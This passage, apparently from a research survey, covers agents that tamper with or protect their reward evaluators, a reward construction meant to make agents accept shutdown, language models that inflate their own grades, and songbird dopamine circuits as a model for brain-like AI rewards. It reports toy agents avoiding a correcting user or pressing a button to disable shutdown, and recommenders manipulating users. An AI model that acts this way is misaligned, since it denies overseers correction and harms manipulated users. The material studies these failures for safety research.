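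In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a chain runs through the evaluator's future parameters, because each future state earns its reward from the version of the evaluator in force at the time. Everitt and colleagues examine a proposal by Schmidhuber to score all planned states with the version in force now, at time k:

- Ordinary objective: Σ_t r(s_t; φ_t)
- Current-reward objective: Σ_t r(s_t; φ_k)

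Changing a future evaluator so that it gives higher rewards no longer raises a plan's score. But the agent may still have a reason to keep the evaluator as it is, which matters when the evaluator is supposed to improve.

Everitt and colleagues test this in a grid where an agent should carry diamonds to a goal area but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent takes its direct route, it walks past a user who corrects the function. Special tiles also let the agent change the function, and an ordinary agent uses them to get rewarded for both rocks and diamonds.

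A current-reward agent's behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later actions. Suppose ten deliveries remain, the current reward function gives 1 for a rock and 0 for a diamond, and a detour around the user lowers the score by 1. The table shows the score of each route.

| Route | Agent that expects to deliver diamonds once corrected | Agent that plans as if its reward will never change |
|---|---|---|
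| Past the user | 0 | 10 |
| Around the user | 9 | 9 |

An agent that takes its own correction into account when planning avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores the correction when planning walks past the user, gets the new reward function and collects diamonds. Only the second version of the proposal suits an evaluator that still has to learn.

But such an agent doesn't protect the evaluator from accidental damage or prepare for a correction it could have foreseen, and it has no reason to seek out a user who isn't on its route. Which kind of agent a designer gets may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

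The same problem arises when the reward depends on a learned representation, because retraining the representation can change the reward for an unchanged situation. This happened to the robot whose goal depended on an encoder that changed. An agent that foresees such a change has a reason to prevent the retraining, or to make sure the reward formula changes along with the representation.

Holding on to an old reward can also be wrong when the evaluator represents a person whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 at first and at +100 once converted. If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, showing him the content yields a net gain from the third step. If his initial ratings count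 throughout, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he changes his mind. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One allows only outcomes that score at least as high as inaction under every reward function Bob could have, and in his case only inaction qualifies.

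### Paying the agent before it acts

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs a reward that gives an agent no reason to resist updates to its goal. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so it has nothing to gain from blocking updates in other ways. A critic then estimates the value Q of each action as if the agent were going to refuse. The agent receives this estimate as its whole reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

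r = Q(s, action with refusal) + δ · (1 if it accepts, otherwise 0)

Suppose a robot is heading to a target worth 10 and δ is 0.1. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour worth 1 leads to a button that disables these requests.

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
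| Button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down, and if its designers forbid it to refuse, it presses the button. Under the new reward, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. In a similar grid test by Hudson, agents trained with this reward usually behaved as intended. Agents trained with the ordinary reward almost never did, and neither did agents given extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept updates.

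Because the critic has to learn Q, each module might influence the other. A critic trained for accuracy benefits if the actor picks actions that are easy to predict. Hudson's remedy is to have two critics compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action. The actor might also choose actions that alter the critic. To prevent this, the system gives the reward after the actor selects an action but before the action takes place, so any change to the critic would come too late to affect that reward.

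The construction still depends on good estimates of what would follow a refusal, so training has to include some refusals. It also doesn't discourage the learner from blocking an update in ways that don't reduce its reward. Hudson's grid tests were small.

*MONA* (2025) likewise limits the agent's reward horizon, by training it at each step only on the immediate reward and an approval score. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but the paper proves that a MONA agent's incentive is limited to the current step.

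### Influence without a plan

A learner with a short horizon can still influence the module that rewards it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement immediately but reduces their trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will choose it. A learner trained only on immediate reward can also learn behaviour that increases later reward.

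Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms whose outputs change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away may exist but stay hidden because the training method never leads the learner to act on it, and changing the method can reveal it.

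Their test is a game in which the learner's reward depends on its present action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting increases the current reward by 0.5 but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A learner with a discount factor of zero considers only the immediate reward, so it should always defect, and learners trained with REINFORCE did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, because a learner that had just cooperated tended to have a higher score when selection took place. Each policy was a single number, the learner's tendency to defect, so it couldn't contain a plan.

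Q-learning failed even without selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A Q-learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Its value estimates therefore mix the effect of its previous action with that of the present one.

Moving each learner to a different copy of the game at every step nearly eliminated the problem, because the benefit of any cooperation then went to the next learner in the copy it had left. The same remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders and also larger changes in who used the service and what they liked. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%.

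The results suggest that if developers co-train several learner-evaluator pairs and keep those with the highest reward, they may select a learner whose outputs happened to shift its evaluator toward giving higher rewards. Choosing pairs by an external check would remove that advantage.

Retraining alone can also lock in a learner's influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the standard theory, in which repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Suppose people give a product an average rating of 2 when they see no prediction, and 2 + 0.5p when they see a prediction p. A model that starts by predicting 2 and retrains on the ratings predicts 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and settles at 4. Its prediction then matches the average rating, but is twice what people would have said without it. If each point of prediction added more than one point to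 the rating, the predictions would grow without limit. The paper also cites findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise such loops.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so good results on the sample are misleading.

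A learner's influence over its reward is most direct when it grades itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When the models' own grades determined their reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarisation, where quality is harder to define. Separating the grades from the reward reduced this inflation, though some overconfidence could remain.

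### Protecting the part that predicts

Demski, who argues that learning to act needs a predictive evaluator, worries in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this predictive layer must be "incorruptible", because an acting layer that could alter it would make its own behaviour look good. But a system can't predict everything, so something has to decide which predictions matter in practice and how much computing power to spend on them. If the acting layer decides, it can influence its own evaluator.

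One reader replied that limited influence can be enough, using the human brain as a model. The acting layer partly controls what the system looks at and whom it talks to, can raise or lower the predictive layer's learning rate, and affects which memories the system replays for training. But every update still moves a prediction towards what was observed, and built-in mechanisms also mark events as important, so the acting layer never has full control.

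How well this works depends on the limits. Suppose a plan succeeds half the time, and the acting layer has the system replay successes nine times as often as failures. Each update moves the predicted success rate towards a real outcome, but the prediction converges on 90%. Learning nine times as fast from successes has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If the acting layer controls only half of the replays and the rest are a random sample, the prediction converges on 70%, which is still too high.

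The reader expected the greatest danger in the middle of training, because early on the system is too simple to corrupt its predictions, and later it may value accurate beliefs because they help it reach its goals. Demski broadly agreed and suggested another safeguard: giving the predictive layer information about what the acting layer is doing. In the replay example, a predictor with information about the nine-to-one bias can weight each success one ninth as much as each failure and recover the true rate of 50%. Demski noted that this protection requires the system's hardware and input channels to remain uncorrupted. Reweighting also requires some failures in the data, so it can't help if the acting layer hides all of them.

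## How do brains turn learned representations into reward?

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult male's song, then practises alone until it can copy it closely. No other bird rewards it for a good attempt, but some of its neurons release more of the chemical dopamine after a better attempt than after a worse one. Dopamine helps to strengthen recently active connections between neurons. Since the bird had to learn the target song, its brain must be turning a learned memory into a reward.

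*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports that finches typically memorise a song by 35 days of age, practise it from about day 40 and settle on a final version at around day 90.

### From the ear to the dopamine neurons

Auditory areas in a songbird's forebrain send signals to a region called AIV, which connects to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. Some of these neurons reach Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that serves song learning. *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) matches the parts of this system to an actor-critic learner.

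| Part of the brain | What it supplies | Counterpart in actor-critic learning |
|---|---|---|
| HVC | The current moment in the song | State |
| LMAN | Random variation in the singing | Exploration |
| AIV | Errors in what the bird has just heard | Reward, with the sign reversed |
| Ventral pallidum | The quality to expect at this moment | The critic's prediction |
| VTA dopamine neurons | Actual quality minus expected quality | Temporal-difference error |
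| Area X | Which variations work at which moment | Actor |

Suppose LMAN happens to raise the pitch of one syllable, and the result sounds better than usual. The dopamine signal follows about 50 milliseconds later. Chen and Goldberg propose that the connections in Area X that were active during the syllable keep a chemical tag for about a tenth of a second, so the dopamine can still strengthen them. The bird then becomes more likely to raise the pitch at that point in the song. Over several days the change moves into the motor pathway, where it persists even when researchers silence LMAN.

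*A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) tested AIV by destroying part of it in young finches that had heard their tutors but not yet begun to imitate them. The eight birds that lost more than half of AIV lost about 87% of their capacity to imitate. Their adult songs differed from their tutors' songs nearly as much as the songs of unrelated birds did. Damage to a neighbouring area had no significant effect on imitation. The AIV lesions did not immediately change how the birds sang. Older birds kept their songs for at least two weeks after losing AIV, whereas deafened birds of the same age lost most of their song's structure within about a week. AIV therefore seems to matter for learning a song but not for producing it.

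The same researchers played short bursts of noise while adult birds sang. Seven of 17 AIV neurons known to connect to the dopamine areas responded. None of 53 such neurons responded when birds listened to a recording of their own song with noise bursts added, so the response depends on the bird's own performance and not just on an unpleasant sound.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues distorted one syllable of a bird's song in a little under half of its repetitions. Of the 14 dopamine neurons they traced from the ventral tegmental area (VTA) to Area X, a region involved in song learning, 13 fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was left undistorted.

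The size of the increase depended on what the bird had reason to expect. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a syllable distorted half the time has an expected quality of 0.5, so a clean repetition is 0.5 better than expected. If the syllable is distorted only 20% of the time, its expected quality is 0.8 and a clean repetition is only 0.2 better. Gadagkar and colleagues measured increases in firing of 67% and 22% in roughly these two conditions. By the same arithmetic, firing should drop more when the usually clean syllable is distorted, but the two drops were about equal. Experiments with ordinary rewards also show that the drop in dopamine neurons' firing depends only weakly on how far a reward falls short of expectation.

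Stimulation experiments give the best evidence that these signals cause learning. When researchers use light to activate the connections from AIV to the VTA each time a bird sings a certain variant of a syllable, the bird gives up that variant, so this input acts as a punishment. *Discrete Evaluative and Premotor Circuits Enable Vocal Learning in Songbirds* (Kearney, Warren et al., 2019) found that stimulating either this input to the VTA or a second one was enough to change a syllable, and that the two had opposite effects.

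In songbirds, the reward signal for singing goes to the vocal motor system. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) reports that fewer than 15% of the VTA's dopamine neurons connect to this system, and that these are the neurons that signal errors in the song. A wrong note can therefore change how the bird sings without changing how it moves around its cage.

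Much of this evidence comes from adult birds and artificial errors, but Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X while young birds practised normally. Dopamine rose when an attempt was closer than recent ones to the bird's eventual adult song, and fell when it was further away. Later attempts that day tended to shift in the direction associated with high dopamine.

The standard here was the bird's own adult song, so a bird that copied its tutor poorly could have produced the same result. In another analysis, while a bird was adding an element of its tutor's syllable to its own, dopamine was higher during attempts that contained the element. Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine but did not alter it. However, *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which young finches that had lost dopamine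 in Area X imitated their tutors poorly.

AIV may not be the only brain area that evaluates song. In *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017) found that roughly one in ten neurons in the outer part of LMAN also changed their firing according to how closely a young bird's syllable matched the tutor's.

### An error signal from cancelling a song

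None of these experiments explains how a brain compares a sound with a memory. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose in *Correctness is its own reward* that a single circuit both memorises the tutor's song and judges the copy. In their model, the circuit learns to cancel the tutor's song, and whatever it fails to cancel is the error.

While the young bird listens to its tutor, the circuit receives the sound together with a timing signal from HVC and learns to subtract the sound expected at each moment. If the tutor's song drives three neurons with strengths of 3, 0 and 1 at some moment, the circuit learns to subtract (3, 0, 1) at that moment, leaving (0, 0, 0). If the bird's own song later drives them at (3, 2, 1), the remainder is (0, 2, 0), which shows how large the mistake is and which neuron registers it. The circuit also produces error signals in a deafened bird, because it keeps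 subtracting a song that never arrives. Weakly electric fish have circuits that work on a similar principle, but use them to filter out signals that they generate themselves.

The circuit can learn without a reward of its own because its learning rules use only the activity of the two neurons that a connection joins. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection when both neurons are active together, and anti-Hebbian learning weakens it. Gong and colleagues built four versions of the circuit that differ in which connections learn. Inhibitory neurons make other neurons less active, so strengthening a path through them also cancels a familiar sound.

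They compared these versions with recordings from an auditory area of adult finches, made first while white noise played over half the repetitions of a syllable and then after the birds were deafened. A few neurons responded more strongly to the noise than to normal singing, and a larger group became more active after deafening. The last column of the table covers a separate test, in which each circuit had to train a simple agent to sing.

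| Connections that learn | Fits the noise recordings | Fits the deafening recordings | Works with sparse timing input | Syllables the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing to excitatory neurons, with no inhibitory neurons | Yes | No | No | All |
| Timing to excitatory neurons, with inhibitory neurons present | Yes | Yes | No | All |
| Excitatory to excitatory | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Excitatory to inhibitory and back | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |

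Connections from HVC to the auditory areas are sparse in real finches, which counts against the first two versions. The last version, which learns by the Hebbian rule, is therefore the best match. However, the recordings come from adults, so they test the finished circuit and not how it develops in a young bird. The model also treats several connected auditory areas as one.

The fourth circuit's average activity depends on the sound, and the sound that produces the least activity counts as correct. The circuit learned in two phases. In the first, it came to react more strongly to differences between sounds. In the second, slower phase, the sound that produced the least activity shifted from silence towards the tutor's song. Gong and colleagues checked this by damaging the trained circuit. When they scrambled the patterns of connection that had changed fastest, the circuit reacted less strongly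 to differences between sounds. When they removed the tutor's song from the slower patterns, the sound that produced the least activity shifted back towards silence.

For the singing test, the agent built each syllable s by mixing ready-made pieces of sound, with mixing weights a that varied randomly around an average μ. The circuit's mean activity r̄ served as a penalty, and the agent learned by

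δ = −10r̄ − V(s), μ ← μ + αδ(a − μ), V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

If r̄ is 0.3, the reward is −3. If the agent expected −4, the prediction error δ is +1. If one mixing weight averages 1 but was 2 on this attempt, a learning rate α of 0.1 moves its average to 1.1. The expected reward rises to −3.9. Learning converged within 2,500 attempts.

A real finch needs tens or even hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn its song, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*. The finch has to control muscles, whereas the agent only mixed sounds. But the agent also used less information than the circuit provides, because averaging over the neurons discards the location of each mistake.

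### Why it helps to memorise before practising

A finch has mostly finished memorising its tutor's song before it starts to practise. Its evaluator therefore trains on data that the learner did not produce, then changes little during practice, much like a frozen reward model.

The cancellation model seems to require that its learning slow down or stop once practice begins. The circuit learns to cancel any sound that repeatedly occurs at a given moment in the song, so if it kept learning at full speed during practice, it would begin to cancel the bird's own singing. If the bird always sang (1, 2, 1), the error would eventually disappear even though the song was wrong. Practising during the first phase of learning would also be a problem, because the lowest point is then still close to silence and a quiet attempt would receive more reward than a good one.

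Some evidence suggests that a bird's memory of its tutor's song becomes independent of the input that formed it. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (2024) reports that cutting one auditory connection to HVC before the bird hears a tutor disrupts song learning, but cutting it afterwards does not. This doesn't rule out later changes to the memory.

The dopamine signal changes during practice because the expected quality rises as the bird improves. An attempt that raises dopamine on day 50 may lower it on day 80. But at any given moment, the expected quality is the same for every variant the bird might sing, so it doesn't affect which variant scores highest.

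### An innate reward for a learned world

A finch's genes only have to connect the right auditory circuit to the right dopamine neurons, not specify a particular song. It is harder to see how genes could make a person want to get out of debt or be kind to a friend.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this problem in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series about how to make AI safe if it learns the way a brain does. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He revised the series in 2026 and explains the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*.

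Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth, and it learns everything from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come largely from the genes and supply the reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

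The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the learning subsystem has learned. For example, a mouse runs away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Its visual cortex might well learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit. Evolution instead produced a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, with a built-in detector for these shapes. This solution doesn't extend to concepts such as debt or popularity, which no built-in detector can recognise.

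Byrnes's proposed link is a set of learned predictors called thought assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. The process runs as follows:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some sweets.
2. Each assessor reads the activity behind the thought and predicts one signal of the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps.
3. The steering subsystem receives these predictions as a kind of scorecard. It combines them with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and decides how good the thought is overall.
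4. A good thought persists and can guide action. A bad one gives way to another.
5. The steering subsystem sends back the signals that actually occurred, and the assessors learn from their errors.

The scorecard always has the same entries, whatever the person has learned, so the genes can specify how to respond to it.

One assessor predicts the overall verdict, much like a critic. The steering subsystem can use this prediction or override it. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that has learned to dread a cue for extremely salty water. When the animal is short of salt, this first assessor still predicts something bad, but another assessor predicts the taste of salt. The steering subsystem combines the taste prediction with the body's need for salt and treats the cue as promising. A system with only a critic would have to taste the water again before changing its estimate.

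In machine-learning terms, the assessors train alongside the learner, while the steering subsystem is frozen and provides the external check. Byrnes presents most of this as a personal hypothesis, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

### How social instincts might find their object

Social instincts are hard to explain because they concern other people, and the learning subsystem learns its own representations of people. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects similar groups to drive social behaviour in humans. Such cells would still need a way to detect that a thought is about another person.

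Two assessors could together give the steering subsystem a rough sign that a thought involves a person and something sad. Evidence from newborns suggests that the brainstem has a crude system that directs attention to faces and speech. Suppose this system sends out a signal whenever somebody is present, and one assessor learns to predict that signal. Because the assessor takes input from the whole world model, it may also come to respond to the thought of an absent friend. A second assessor learns to predict tears. In Byrnes's example, it might respond to the idea of kittens shivering in the rain, even when no kitten is in sight. If both assessors are active, an innate circuit could make the thought unpleasant and motivate help.

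This sketch shows only that the link is possible. Byrnes still lists working out the real circuits as an open problem. The link would also be imprecise, since an assessor that has learned from faces and voices might respond to a doll. For many thoughts, such as concern for strangers in another century, the steering subsystem never sends a signal to correct the assessor's prediction.

Designers of a brain-like AI would face the same difficulty. They could write any reward function they liked, but a rule that rewards human welfare has to locate that concept in a world model that doesn't exist yet when they write the rule, and whose contents will have no labels. Byrnes argues that the wrong rule would produce an AI indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right one. The revised series therefore makes designing reward functions a research priority, alongside studying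 human social instincts.

### Objections to Byrnes's account

Byrnes expects the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. They think evolution has equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Others compare the cortex to a model that evolution has already pretrained. Byrnes values evolutionary psychology but thinks this framework is mistaken, and names the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally. The disagreement matters because if every human cortex had a concept of "person" in a predictable place, the genes could attach a reward to it directly, and most of the difficulty would disappear.

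Another objection, from a funder of AI safety work, is that a desire for justice comes from reason, not from the hypothalamus. Byrnes replies that if the game-playing program MuZero received zero reward for everything, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that the reward must include a social instinct, since a desire for justice might develop from other drives. The findings in rodents are more direct evidence. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is, but accepts that some philosophers deny it.

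One reader asked whether a drive such as curiosity might come from how the forebrain is organised. Byrnes agreed that forebrain signals contribute to the reward and that the boundary is partly conventional. But in the cases Byrnes knows, it makes more sense to assign the circuit that determines the reward to the brainstem and hypothalamus.

Another reader pointed out that language models are mostly helpful, which might mean that developers already know how to make an AI behave well. Byrnes considers these models irrelevant to brain-like AI because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, not from maximising a reward. This reply is weaker for models trained extensively with reinforcement learning, some of which have learned to exploit their rewards.

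A third suggestion was to start with a trained model and build a steering system that points to concepts the model already has. Byrnes has a similar plan, and the probes that Prasad and colleagues used to reward a language model work in much the same way. But Byrnes warns against relying on being able to read a model's contents. A world model could have millions of entries, some of them hard to put into words, and a brain-like AI would keep changing them as it learned. Its developers would have to pause it repeatedly to check what each entry now meant, and a less careful competitor might skip this.
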